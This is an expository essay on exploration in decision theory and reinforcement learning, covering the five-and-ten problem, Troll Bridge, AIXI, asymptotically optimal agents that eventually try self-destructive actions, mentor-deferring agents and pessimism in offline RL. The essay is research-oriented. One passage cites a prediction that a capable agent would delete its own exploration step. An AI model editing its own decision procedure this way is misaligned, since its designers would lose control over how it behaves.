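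Suppose the pessimist starts both lists at $0 and takes the $5 in case of a tie. If it could prove that it will not take the $10, it would record $0 for the $10 bill and either $0 or $5 for the $5 bill, and would take the $5 either way. Such a proof would therefore make it avoid the $10, so by Löb's theorem the proof exists and the pessimist takes the $5. If ties go to the $10 instead, the same argument shows that it avoids the $5 and takes the $10, so its success depends on an arbitrary detail of its code. With these two bills, the optimist succeeds if its list for the $10 bill starts anywhere above $5. An agent that doesn't know the payoffs in advance needs to start its lists at the highest possible payoff.

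### Exploring with a small probability

The chicken rule has a counterpart for agents that learn from a market. In Garrabrant's version of ε-exploration, the agent first looks up the market's probability that it will take each bill. If the probability for one bill is below a small number ε, the agent takes that bill. Otherwise it compares the two estimates as before.

This settles the rich trader's bets. Suppose ε is 1% and the trader has to risk $50 in every round to keep the price down. It loses $50 about once every hundred rounds, so even a million dollars runs out after about two million rounds. The other traders can then correct the price, and the agent takes the $10 in all but a fraction ε of rounds. Unlike an optimistic agent, which assumes something favourable about the untaken bill, this agent has to try the bill even while believing it to be worthless, and then bases its beliefs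 on the results.

The trials also have to be unpredictable to the agent. Demski and Garrabrant note that an agent that could tell when it was about to explore might treat those rounds as a separate case and learn nothing from them about ordinary rounds.

As with slot machines, the losses from a constant ε never stop. At 1%, the agent loses an average of 5 cents per round. A 2017 post based on an idea of Garrabrant's, *density zero exploration*, describes how to reduce that loss to almost nothing. The agent should explore ever more rarely, so that the share of exploratory rounds falls to zero, but often enough that the trials never stop. If it explores in round *n* with probability 1/2ⁿ, it can expect only one trial in total, and a rich enough trader can survive that. If the probability is 1/*n*, the agent can expect about 14 trials in the first million rounds, and the expected number grows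 without limit.

A trader can still get around this by betting against the $10 only in rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, where the agent explores with probability 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. These probabilities add up to no more than one expected trial, so the agent may go wrong in those rounds forever. The post therefore assigns a weight to every set of rounds that an efficient program could pick out. In the *k*th round of each set, the agent explores with a probability of at least the set's weight divided by *k*. The expected number of trials is then infinite on every such set, while the overall exploration rate still falls to zero.

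*A difficulty with density zero exploration* found in 2018 that the obvious way to prove that the trials continue forever doesn't work if the market learns only after long delays whether the agent explored. According to an update to the post, the problem goes away if the feedback arrives within a reasonable delay.

### When one trial is too many

These repairs work because the agent can take the wrong bill and choose again in the next round. *Musings on Exploration*, a post from April 2018, lists actions that nobody should explore: launching a nuclear arsenal, flying downward when close to the ground, and overwriting one's own source code with random bits. An agent that never stops exploring would eventually take all of these actions.

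Exploring more rarely only delays this. Suppose one action destroys all future value, and the agent tries it in round *n* with probability 1/*n*, starting in the second round. After *N* rounds, the chance that it has never tried the action is 1/*N*, or one in a thousand after 1,000 rounds. If the probability is instead 1/2ⁿ, starting in the first round, the agent has about a 29% chance of never trying the action. But this second schedule lets a rich trader keep its money, because the trader loses it only if the agent takes the action repeatedly, and the agent can't survive taking it even once. The post on density-zero exploration acknowledges this conflict.

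*Musings on Exploration* adds that logical inductor decision theory hides the danger because it scores each round separately, which leaves out the loss of future rounds. The post recommends exploring only when the agent, given its beliefs about traps, expects to gain more from the information than it loses by exploring. It acknowledges that such an agent might get stuck permanently if it starts out believing that every unfamiliar action leads to hell, a case Leike and Hutter constructed. It suggests letting a human choose in doubtful cases.

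The 2021 post *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* takes a similar view. An agent with forced exploration would eventually press a button that destroys the world, so the post proposes that agents experiment only for the value of the information. To guarantee successful learning, it suggests assuming, for example, that there are no traps and that the agent is almost certain of this.

Views differ on how much an agent can safely learn about traps. According to *Musings on Exploration*, most real traps leave clues elsewhere, as when small nuclear tests show that firing a whole arsenal would be a disaster. A reply to the post describes a future civilisation that can escape the death of the universe only through a controlled collapse of the vacuum. Experiments to learn whether this is safe might themselves set off an uncontrolled collapse. Since no safe clue exists in that case, the reply accepts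 an agent that acts as well as our own beliefs allow.

*Musings on Exploration* also predicts that a capable agent would delete its exploration step, since expected utility is higher without it, but another reply argues that an agent that understood why it needs the step would keep it. The chicken rule is easier to defend here than random exploration, because a sound agent never has to carry out the threatened action.

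### When a trial differs from a choice

Exploration can mislead an agent even if nothing is irreversible, because an action may have different consequences when it is unexpected than when the agent takes it routinely. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code and wants someone who would not steal. A rare random theft might go unpunished and look profitable, but an agent that steals as a policy would not get the job.

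Garrabrant makes the same point with the two bills. The agent's utility is now

(*A* + 100 · *P*) / 1000,

where *A* is the value of the bill it takes and *P* is the market's probability that it will take the $5. The agent still gains a little by taking the $10, but it gains far more if the market expects it to take the $5.

| What the market expects | Agent takes $5 | Agent takes $10 |
|---|---|---|
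| $5, almost certainly | 0.105 | 0.110 |
| $10, almost certainly | 0.005 | 0.010 |

The market can't predict when the agent will explore, so *P* is the same whichever bill the agent takes in an exploratory round. Taking the $10 therefore earns 0.005 more in every comparison. The agent learns to take the $10 nearly always, and the market comes to predict this. The agent then gets about 0.010, whereas an agent that reliably took the $5 would get about 0.105. The trials correctly measure the effect of taking a bill unexpectedly, but not the effect of being the kind of agent that takes it. This resembles Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which a predictor rewards people it expects to give up a smaller prize.

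*Predictable Exploration*, a 2017 post, tries letting the agent explore in a way that others can foresee. The original difficulty returns if the agent can also foresee which action it will take, because its estimates for the other actions are again based on cases that never happen. The post suggests letting an earlier, less informed stage of the market choose a policy for a later stage to follow, but it leaves open how early the earlier stage should be.

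*Musings on Exploration* describes a harsher example, a version of Troll Bridge in which an agent gets 0.5 for staying on its side of a bridge and 1 for crossing safely. A troll blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses because of an exploration step, and only then, leaving the agent with 0. If the agent starts with a low estimate for crossing, each exploratory crossing yields 0 and seems to confirm the estimate. The agent therefore never chooses to cross and keeps getting 0.5, although an ordinary decision to cross would have earned it 1.

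*Musings on Exploration* opposes forced exploration but still considers this test unfair. The troll punishes the agent for running experiments, and a troll could target some feature of nearly every method of learning by trial. For example, if the agent adds a bonus for uncertainty, the troll can blow up the bridge whenever the bonus is large. The post exempts Thompson sampling, but a reply points out that this method also relies on random draws, which a troll could exploit. The simple troll fails against an agent that starts out expecting a safe crossing, because that agent crosses by ordinary choice. It gets 1 every time and never finds out about the troll.

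*Troll Bridge*, a 2019 post that presents results by Sam Eisenstat, describes a version of the problem in which favourable initial beliefs don't help. Crossing a troll's bridge safely is worth 10, being blown up is worth −10 and staying is worth 0. The agent follows the chicken rule, which makes it cross if it assigns probability zero to crossing. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected utility. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

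Suppose the agent can prove that crossing leads to −10. If it still crosses, the chicken rule must be the reason, since crossing didn't look better. The troll then blows up the bridge, so crossing does lead to −10. The agent has now shown that if it can prove crossing leads to −10, then crossing does lead to −10. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove that crossing leads to −10 without the initial assumption. It doesn't cross, because it is certain that the bridge would explode. It would stay even if the explosion lost it only a millionth of a point, because it never weighs the risk against the gain. According to the post, an exploring agent based on a logical inductor might cross safely for a long time, gaining 10 each round, and then stop permanently once it finds the proof.

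Commenters disagreed about whether the agent is making a mistake. One argued that the reasoning is sane, because an agent that crosses must have proved that crossing is a good idea, which amounts to proving its own logic consistent, and only an inconsistent system can do that. The reply was that a chess player should work out what a move leads to before asking whether only a mad player would make it. Otherwise the player might reject a good move only because they never make it. The same error occurs in the five-and-ten problem, and the chicken rule, which was supposed to prevent it, makes the troll's version possible. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* proposes solving this with an agent whose estimate of what an action would cause agrees with its conditional estimate in real situations but may differ from it inside a hypothetical argument. The post says that nobody has yet constructed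 such an agent.

### The dispute over single decisions

Unlike a slot machine player, a person choosing just once between $5 and $10 has no later rounds in which to use what they learn by exploring, and can know the $5 is worth less without having taken it.

Commenters on *An environment for studying counterfactuals*, a post from July 2018, disagreed about whether exploration is a hack. One said it is, because a good theory of decisions should need only the uncertainty that an agent naturally has before it finishes thinking, when it might still find a good argument for any option. Another asked why, in that case, practically all bandit algorithms rely on trying options that look worse. A third answered that trying an arm for information is sensible over many rounds, but that exploring in a single decision, only to make the probabilities well defined, is a hack. In a further reply, a commenter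 accepted that exploration is a hack but was willing to rely on it for now.

A reply to *Musings on Exploration* defends exploration in single decisions by arguing that an agent can learn from simpler versions of itself. An agent with enough computing power to simulate a slightly smaller agent facing the same two bills can see what happens when that agent takes the $10. A few agents in such a series would explore and suffer for it, and the rest would learn from them. The response was that the standard version still requires each agent in an endless series of decisions to keep exploring, so it doesn't reduce the danger from traps. In addition, simulated trials give the right answer only if the simulation includes the trap.

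### Plain optimism and plain pessimism with the two bills

The proof-based agent did well under optimism, but under pessimism its choice depended on how it broke ties. In the learned version, an agent might ignore the market's estimate for any bill it has never taken and assume the best or the worst instead. Suppose utilities lie between 0 and 1, each bill's utility never changes, and the agent has so far taken only one of the bills. Over the next 100 rounds, it earns the following amounts.

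| | Has only taken the $5 | Has only taken the $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Optimist | $1,000 | $995 or $1,000 |
| Pessimist | $500 | $1,000 |

The optimist assumes that the untried bill has a utility of 1, which is correct if that bill is the $10. If it is the $5, the optimist loses at most $5 on a single test. The pessimist assumes that the untried bill is worth nothing and stays with the one it knows. If the known bill is the $5, the pessimist has the same false belief about the $10 that the rich trader had to spend a fortune to maintain.

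Optimism works here only if the agent is careful about what it counts as evidence. If it accepts the market price as evidence, it will conclude that the $10 is worth almost nothing and can no longer assume a favourable value. It has to rely on settled contracts instead. It also still needs something like the chicken rule, because it can't look for the best result among the worlds where it takes the $10 if it has already proved that there are none.

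*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) turns this idea into a general theory. An agent considers many hypotheses, each of which recommends an action and promises a reward. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent expects, the agent must keep testing it, and may continue to reject it only if the rewards fall short of the promises by a growing total. The agent's own expectations must also not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run.

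In the choice between the two bills, one hypothesis recommends the $10 and promises a utility of 1. An agent that expects 0.5 has to test it, and every test yields the promised utility. The agent then has no grounds for rejecting the hypothesis, so it must raise its own expectation to 1, which it can meet only by taking the $10 in nearly every round. A hypothesis that the $10 is worthless has no influence, because the agent only has to test hypotheses that promise more than it expects. Oesterheld and colleagues show that an agent can meet these requirements by holding an auction among its hypotheses in each round. The highest bidder chooses the action, pays what it promised and keeps the reward. Since winning requires a high promise, a hypothesis can't gain control by predicting that an untaken action would be bad.

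Oesterheld and colleagues consider random exploration an implausible demand on a rational agent, and their theory does not require it. But they limit the theory to agents that seek the best reward in the present round, regardless of later consequences. If a false hypothesis keeps predicting a high reward for a fatal action, the agent has to test the hypothesis repeatedly, and the first test will kill the agent.

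## Agents built to learn any environment: destroyed by exploring or frozen by fear

The hypothesis auction of Oesterheld and colleagues ignores later consequences, so a fatal action can defeat it. But planning ahead does not remove the problem. Some theoretical agents plan for the future and consider every environment that a computer program could simulate. If such an agent is certain to learn to act optimally in any of them, it will eventually try whatever might destroy it. Other such agents avoid this because they stop exploring or never start.

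The best known of these agents is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. An environment, in this setting, is any rule that gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward, given everything that has happened so far. AIXI does not assume that the environment has a limited number of states, that the same situation ever returns, or that anyone will reset it. It starts with a positive probability for every computable environment, usually higher for those that a shorter program can simulate, and updates these probabilities as it learns. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) defines AIXI as following the policy that is best in the weighted mixture of all these environments. No computer could run AIXI exactly, but theorists use it as a model of a powerful goal-directed agent.

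AIXI chooses actions by their Bayesian expected value, so it is neither optimistic nor pessimistic. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that AIXI explores only when it expects the information to be useful, and stops exploring once it is certain enough about its environment.

### Optimal inside a trap

No agent can guarantee sublinear regret in environments with traps, so researchers have looked for a standard that an agent can meet. Lattimore and Hutter proposed two in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011). At each step, both standards use the history so far to compare the value the agent's policy can expect from then on with the highest value any policy could expect. Values are discounted and scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment it considers, the gap between the two values shrinks to zero with probability 1. It is weakly asymptotically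 optimal if the average gap over time shrinks to zero with probability 1. For example, with two slot machine arms that pay 1 with probability 2/3 and 1/3, the strong version requires the chance of pulling the worse arm to approach zero, while the weak version requires only that the worse arm's share of all pulls approach zero.

Both values are measured from the agent's present situation, as in Hutter's way of counting mistakes, so they are equal for an agent in a trap where the reward is 0 forever, and that agent counts as optimal. Sunehag and Hutter (2015), in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an agent can even make itself optimal in this sense by self-destructing. Regret would still include the lost reward. To prove that regret is sublinear, *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) has to assume that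 an agent can follow the worst policy up to any point, switch to the best one, and still recover most of the value.

Laurent Orseau disproved Hutter's conjecture that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal. Three agents that explore more than AIXI do meet one of the standards. Two of them are weakly asymptotically optimal. One uses Thompson sampling: it samples an environment, acts for a while as if it were the true one, and then samples again. The other, BayesExp, explores in bursts whenever it expects to learn more than a threshold amount, which falls over time.

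The third, Inq, meets the strong standard if its horizon does not keep growing. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) introduced it in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*. Inq plans exploratory "expeditions" of every length and follows them more often when it expects to learn more from them. Its initial uncertainty is finite, so it can learn only a finite amount, and its exploration probability falls to zero. Inq has to act partly at random because no deterministic policy can be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments.

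### Why such an agent must try everything

Asymptotic optimality requires only that an agent eventually do as well as it still can. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved that even this is dangerous. Their theorem applies to any event, including the agent's own destruction. An event is accessible if the agent keeps returning to some recognisable situation from which a computable plan would cause the event within a fixed number of steps and with at least some fixed probability. With probability 1, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent either causes the event or reaches a point after which the event is no longer accessible. The theorem assumes that the true environment offers no way to get near-maximal reward forever, which Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven Assumption.

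The core of the proof is an argument about untried actions. Suppose an agent keeps coming across a red lever, and there is some chance it will pull the lever exactly seven times in its whole existence. A second environment is identical to the real one until the eighth pull, which brings a reward of 1 on every step from then on. A program could simulate this environment, so the agent must become optimal there too. But if it stops after seven pulls, it never finds out which of the two environments it is in. Each time it passes the lever in the second one, it gets less than the value of 1 it could have by pulling. That gap never closes, which contradicts the assumption that the agent is asymptotically optimal. The same argument works for any number of pulls, so the agent must pull the lever infinitely often.

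Cohen and colleagues extend this to plans of any length. If an agent repeatedly carried out all but the last step of a plan but completed it only seven times, the eighth completion might lead to heaven. The agent must therefore complete every computable plan infinitely often, from every recognisable situation that keeps recurring. If one of those plans has even a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent is certain to be destroyed eventually. The same result holds for weakly asymptotically optimal agents if the situation recurs with positive frequency.

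The agent has to test the lever even if it considers the second environment extremely unlikely, because asymptotic optimality has to hold in every environment. One of the three authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing out. An asymptotically optimal agent would eventually have to try.

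The agent survives only if its destruction becomes inaccessible. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world would have to lose much of its ability before it could no longer destroy itself. They mention that mental hospitals treat even a pen as dangerous. "Incapacitation" fits less well if the environment was harmless from the start, which the theorem also allows. Parents try to give children something close to a harmless environment, where a child can break an arm while exploring but not a neck. The theorem gives no time scale, so an agent might run for a very long time before its exploration destroys it.

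### How much depends on there being no heaven

The proof needs the No Heaven Assumption because an agent that already receives nearly the maximum has little to gain from the lever. The assumption is fairly weak, since it allows the agent to receive the maximal reward infinitely often, as long as its value does not approach 1. An agent that earns 0.99 on every step satisfies the assumption, so it must still try everything to gain at most 0.01.

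Designers could try to use the exception by giving an agent near-maximal rewards forever and making sure it recognises this. The agent could then stop exploring, but Cohen and colleagues observe that this basically amounts to freezing its policy. The exception does not help the three existing agents, which try everything whether or not a heaven is within reach.

A more promising solution is to let the agent stay permanently up to ε below the optimal value. The lever argument then fails once the agent's value stays above 1 − ε, because even heaven would add less than ε. Kim and Lee prove a guarantee of this type for their agent AIQI, which predicts its future rewards directly, without a model of the environment. But AIQI achieves this by taking a random action with a fixed probability, so it still keeps trying every short sequence of actions. Their proof allows an exploration rate of up to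 ε(1 − γ)/10, where γ is the discount factor. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, that is one step in 1,000. If AIQI explores at this rate with two actions, one of them always fatal, it survives about 2,000 steps on average even if it never chooses the fatal action deliberately.

### Letting someone else explore

Cohen and colleagues propose the more modest goal of doing at least as well as a mentor. Their agent, Mentee, never explores by itself. At each step, it calculates how much it expects to learn about the environment and the mentor's policy if the mentor takes over for a while. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over control. When it keeps control, it takes the action with the highest expected reward.

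If Mentee's horizon stays bounded and its initial hypotheses include the true environment and the mentor's true policy, its probability of deferring to the mentor falls to zero and its value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's. The mentor doesn't have to be an expert, but must be trusted not to explore recklessly. Mentee's exploration is then as safe as the mentor, but Mentee can still destroy itself by generalising badly and choosing a fatal action because it looks best. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* adds pessimism to a similar arrangement.

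Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee in a simulated 10 × 10 grid. Each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap, which gave a reward of −30 on every step forever. Dispensers were equally common, stood at least five moves from the start, and gave a reward of 1 with 75% probability. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward on average than the mentor, and more than Inq, BayesExp and the Thompson sampling agent, which all explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on 6.7% of steps (± 2.5 percentage points).

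At the start, the agents considered each cell equally likely to be empty, a wall, a dispenser or a trap. Entering an unknown cell was therefore a terrible bet, because a one-in-four chance of −30 per step averages −7.5, and no dispenser gives a reward above 1. The asymptotically optimal agents explored anyway, as expected from the theorem. The experiment is less informative about Mentee's rule for asking, because the other agents had no mentor and so no safe way to learn where the traps were.

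### When another try no longer pays

The theorem does not apply to AIXI because AIXI is not asymptotically optimal, and Cohen and colleagues give a simple example of how such an agent stops exploring. One action always pays 0.5. The other pays 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to this step never coming, 1/4 to it being step 0, 1/12 to step 1, 1/24 to step 2, and so on. It values each reward 90% as much as the same reward one step earlier.

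If the agent never explores, its value is 0.5. Suppose it tries the second action once, at step 0. With probability 1/4, it receives 1 from then on. Otherwise it loses one step's reward and returns to the first action, which leaves a value of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. On average, the try is worth

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875,

so the agent should explore.

Now suppose that the agent tries the second action at step 100 and still gets nothing. This rules out every starting time up to step 100 and raises the probability of "never" to 102/103. Even if the other 1/103 were certain to bring the maximum value at once, another try would be worth at most

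(102/103) × 0.45 + 1/103 ≈ 0.455.

That is less than 0.5, and it will stay below 0.5 because taking the first action gives the agent no information about the second, so the agent never explores again. By the same calculation, one failed try at step 9 or later ends exploration permanently.

After the failure at step 100, the agent thinks there is only about a 1% chance that it is missing something. If the second action starts giving rewards at step 150, the agent will still collect 0.5 per step forever when it could get 1. Rothschild's seller stops learning for the same reason, and neither case involves a trap. Cohen and colleagues think it is reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring this way, given what happens to agents that don't.

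### A prior full of hell

An agent can also stop for much worse reasons. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed that AIXI will keep following almost any policy if it starts with the wrong prior, or set of initial probabilities. They call such a prior dogmatic.

For any computable policy, such as "always stay in this room", we can construct an environment that matches the agent's ordinary expectations as long as it follows the policy, but gives 0 reward forever once it deviates. Suppose the agent's prior gives this environment a probability of about 99% and leaves 1% for the ordinary mixture of all computable environments. Leaving the room is then worth at most about 0.01, because its value is 0 in the constructed environment and at most 1 in the others. Staying is worth the same as under the ordinary mixture, since both parts of the prior agree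 about what happens if the agent stays. The agent therefore stays as long as it expects more than 0.01 from staying.

Experience can't correct this belief, because both parts of the prior make the same predictions as long as the agent stays. Every observation therefore supports them equally, and the odds remain 99 to 1. The rich trader's void bets in the five-and-ten problem go uncorrected for the same reason. The prior still doesn't rule out any computable environment, since each has a positive probability within the remaining 1%.

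In a bandit problem, a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI on any arm that has a positive expected reward. In a task that pays 1 for each correctly predicted bit, it can keep AIXI on a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than tossing a coin. AIXI abandons the policy only if the policy's expected reward is close to zero, because then, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* puts it, the agent has little to lose. An agent that cares only about the next reward still succeeds at predicting bits, because the threat of hell later on does not affect it.

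The lever argument and the dogmatic prior each rely on an environment that agrees with everything the agent has observed. In the lever argument, another try leads to heaven, while under the dogmatic prior, the first deviation leads to hell. An asymptotically optimal agent gives every such possibility full weight, while a Bayesian agent weights each one by its prior.

This suggests that a sensible prior would solve the problem. *Musings on Exploration* argues that a world needs a longer description if it has an extra law of nature that applies only when the agent takes one particular action, so it should start with a lower probability. If the law takes 20 bits to describe and each bit halves the probability, that world starts out about a million times less likely than the same world without the law. A law that leads to heaven would take about as many bits, so the possible harm and the possible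 benefit should roughly cancel out.

But the length of a description depends on the language. Leike and Hutter regard their dogmatic prior as unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one. Requiring that a suspicious language can run programs from an ordinary one with little extra code would not rule out dogmatic priors. In their construction, ten extra bits are enough, even when the agent will stick to its policy as long as the policy's expected value is above about 0.001.

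Extra exploration can also help. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, adding Thompson sampling to AIXI reduces the problem. BayesExp converges on average whatever its prior, but Leike and Hutter note that it has to take exploratory actions it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Exploring to overcome a bad prior therefore exposes the agent again to the danger that Cohen and colleagues describe.

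### An agent that trusts its most favourable hypothesis

Sunehag and Hutter designed agents with the opposite attitude, building on their earlier paper *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012). The simplest version has a finite list of deterministic environments, including the true one. The agent picks the environment that offers the highest value and follows the best policy for it. If an observation contradicts this environment, the agent removes every environment the observation rules out and chooses again.

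The agent may settle on a false hypothesis, but this does no harm. If nothing ever contradicts it, the agent receives the rewards that the hypothesis predicts. The true environment is still on the list and offers no more than that, so the agent is doing as well as possible from that point on. A pessimist has no such guarantee, as the slot machine example shows.

Each contradiction removes at least one environment, which limits the number of mistakes. With *N* environments and discount factor γ, the agent's value is more than ε below the best attainable value on at most

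(*N* − 1) · ln(1 / (ε(1 − γ))) / (1 − γ)

steps. (Values here are plain discounted sums, so with γ = 0.9 they can be as high as 10.) For 100 environments, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, this comes to about 4,560 steps.

A long list of environments makes the bound useless unless the environments share parts that the agent can test separately. Sunehag and Hutter give the example of an environment described by a fixed set of yes-or-no features. Twenty features allow 1,048,576 environments but only 40 "laws", each giving one value for one feature. Every contradiction removes a law and all environments that depend on it, so the agent needs at most 20 contradictions to identify the true environment.

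The guarantees weaken as the setting becomes more general. When outcomes are random, no single observation proves a hypothesis false. The agent therefore compares how probable the observed history is under each remaining environment, and drops any environment whose probability is less than *z* times the highest. This could remove the true environment, so with *N* environments the guarantee holds only with probability 1 − *z*(*N* − 1), which is about 99% for *N* = 100 and *z* = 0.0001. For an infinite list of deterministic environments, the agent adds hypotheses gradually and can become weakly asymptotically optimal. If the list contains every computable deterministic environment, the lever argument applies to this agent too.

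One of their examples shows how much an agent can lose by being optimistic. The agent stands at one end of a row of six squares. Its own square gives a reward of 0, the next four give −1, and the last gives either 1 or −1. With γ = 0.9, walking to the end has a value of about 3.1 if the last square is good and about −6.1 if it is bad, counting the trip back. At even odds, the average is −1.5, so a Bayesian agent stays where it is and may never learn the last square's reward. An optimistic agent walks to the end and finds out. Because it can walk back, it loses at most about 6.1.

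Sunehag and Hutter accept that this departs from the usual standard of rationality, which treats the two sides of a bet symmetrically. Their optimist has several sets of probabilities and accepts a bet if it looks favourable under any one of them, so it may accept either side. Their defence is that the agent makes a long series of choices and learns the outcome of a bet only if it accepts. Reversing the roles of accepting and rejecting gives a rational pessimist, which accepts a bet only if it looks favourable under every set of probabilities.

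Their optimist is also more selective than an agent that explores for information alone. If one option is worth between 0 and 0.3 and another between 0.7 and 0.8, the optimist never tries the first, however uncertain its value, because even its best case is worse than the second's worst. It tests whether promising options are as good as they might be, but not how bad the poor ones are. It therefore avoids only the traps that it already knows offer little reward.

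None of these guarantees protects the agent from a trap that looks attractive, because they apply to its position after the mistake. Sunehag and Hutter acknowledge that agents can achieve them by doing things they obviously should not. They suggest having a pessimist first rule out every action that leads to disaster in any environment on the list, then having an optimist choose among the rest. This might work with a short list, although the pessimist may rule out the best action. In the symmetric trap, it rules out both actions. With all computable environments on the list, it would rule out everything, because for any action there is a program in which that action leads to hell.

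### What counts as a trap

A comment on *Musings on Exploration* questions whether traps are a property of the environment itself or depend on how someone describes it. Suppose action A leads to heaven with probability 70% and to hell with probability 30%, while action B leads to each with probability 50%. If the world itself is random in this way and the agent knows the odds, it should take A. A fully informed agent would do the same, so the agent's regret is zero whatever the outcome.

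We can also describe the same situation as uncertainty about which of several deterministic worlds is real. If the results of A and B are independent, there are four such worlds.

| A leads to | B leads to | Probability | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heaven | Heaven | 35% | Either |
| Heaven | Hell | 35% | A |
| Hell | Heaven | 15% | B |
| Hell | Hell | 15% | Neither helps |

A Bayesian agent still takes A and still reaches heaven 70% of the time. But an agent that knows which world it is in now reaches heaven 85% of the time. In the third world, A is an irreversible mistake that the Bayesian agent could not have foreseen. The second description has a trap that the first lacks, even though the choice and the odds are the same, because it attributes the uncertain outcome to the agent's ignorance instead of to chance.

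The comment gives a realistic example from quantum physics. Suppose we believe quantum events are truly random, but a deeper theory could predict them. A gamble on such an event might be the best choice available to someone who knows only quantum theory, but look suicidal to someone who knows the deeper theory.

The commenter therefore settles for an agent that acts optimally given its designers' beliefs. The commenter adds that people use exploratory methods such as posterior sampling (a form of Thompson sampling for MDPs) partly because the Bayes-optimal policy is harder to compute.

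How we divide up our uncertainty affects only whether the agent could have known better, and therefore whether a regret guarantee is possible. It doesn't change how bad hell is or how often the agent ends up there. A Bayesian agent avoids this ambiguity because it needs only the overall odds, but its choice is no better than those odds. For example, an agent with a dogmatic prior that never leaves its room is also acting optimally given its beliefs.

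## A fixed dataset with actions missing: the case for pessimism

The agents discussed so far could gather more evidence by acting, even if some of them chose not to. In offline reinforcement learning, the learner has only a fixed record of which actions others took and what happened next. It must choose a policy from that record without trying anything before the policy goes into use. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) explains why people accept this limit. When patients, students or customers are part of the environment, an accurate simulator is hard to build, and a learner that experiments on real people can harm them. Hospitals and companies, however, already have logs of their normal operations.

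The main advantage of optimism is that trying an overrated action corrects the estimate. An offline learner can't run further trials, so if it overrates an action, the error carries over into the finished policy, and nobody discovers it until the policy is running.

### One familiar arm and a thousand others

Suppose a dataset records pulls of 1,001 slot machine arms, where every pull pays 1 or 0. One arm has a true average of 0.8 and paid 1 on 800 of its 1,000 recorded pulls. Each of the other 1,000 arms has a true average of 0.5 and only one recorded pull. The learner sees only the dataset and must choose one arm to use from then on.

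About 500 of the rarely pulled arms paid on their single pull, so each has an average of 1. A greedy rule, which picks the arm with the highest average, chooses one of these lucky arms and then earns 0.5 per pull instead of 0.8. This is practically certain, since the rule picks the familiar arm only if all thousand single pulls failed. Even a million pulls of the familiar arm would not help, because its average would still be about 0.8, below the lucky arms' 1.

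A lower-confidence-bound rule works like UCB1 but subtracts the bonus instead of adding it. One suitable margin to subtract is

√(ln(*k*/δ) / (2*n*)),

where *n* is the number of pulls of the arm, *k* is the number of arms and δ is the accepted probability that at least one lower bound is too high. With δ = 5%, the arms compare as follows.

| Arm | Pulls | Average | Margin | Average minus margin | Average plus margin |
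|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 1,000 | 0.8 | 0.07 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Lucky | 1 | 1 | 2.23 | −1.23 | 3.23 |
| Unlucky | 1 | 0 | 2.23 | −2.23 | 2.23 |

The pessimist picks the familiar arm, while the optimist, like the greedy rule, picks one that looks good by luck. Because the dataset is fixed, the optimist gets no further pulls that would correct its estimate.

Jiang and Xie give a short proof that the pessimist's choice is safe whenever all the lower bounds hold. The chosen arm's true average is at least its lower bound, which is at least as high as the best arm's because the rule picks the highest lower bound. The learner therefore loses at most the difference between the best arm's true average and its lower bound. This difference is at most twice the best arm's margin (0.14 in the example), and the thousand other arms affect it only through the logarithm of *k*.

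A Bayesian can avoid the greedy rule's mistake without being pessimistic. One who initially considers every average between 0 and 1 equally likely would estimate a lucky arm at 2/3 after its one success, and would also choose the familiar arm. But this protection depends on the prior. If each of the other arms had four recorded pulls, about 62 of them would have succeeded every time. The same Bayesian would estimate those arms at 5/6 and choose one of them, while the lower-confidence-bound rule would still pick the familiar arm. A Bayesian who looked at the thousand arms together would notice that about half of all their pulls failed, and would not mistake the lucky arms for good ones.

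### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

The greedy rule's mistake is an example of the overestimation that occurs whenever a learner picks the highest of several noisy estimates. Suppose ten actions are all worth 0, and the learner's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten averages about 1.54, and the highest of a thousand would average about 3.24. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, call this a spurious correlation. The same data produce both the errors and the choice, so the learner tends to choose actions whose values it has overestimated.

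Planning over several steps makes the problem worse. To estimate the value of a state, a learner typically takes the highest estimate among the actions available there. It then uses this inflated number to estimate the actions that lead to the state, and takes the highest again. If there are ten equally good actions at every step and each estimate adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the inflation is about 0.15 per step, or about 3 points over 20 steps.

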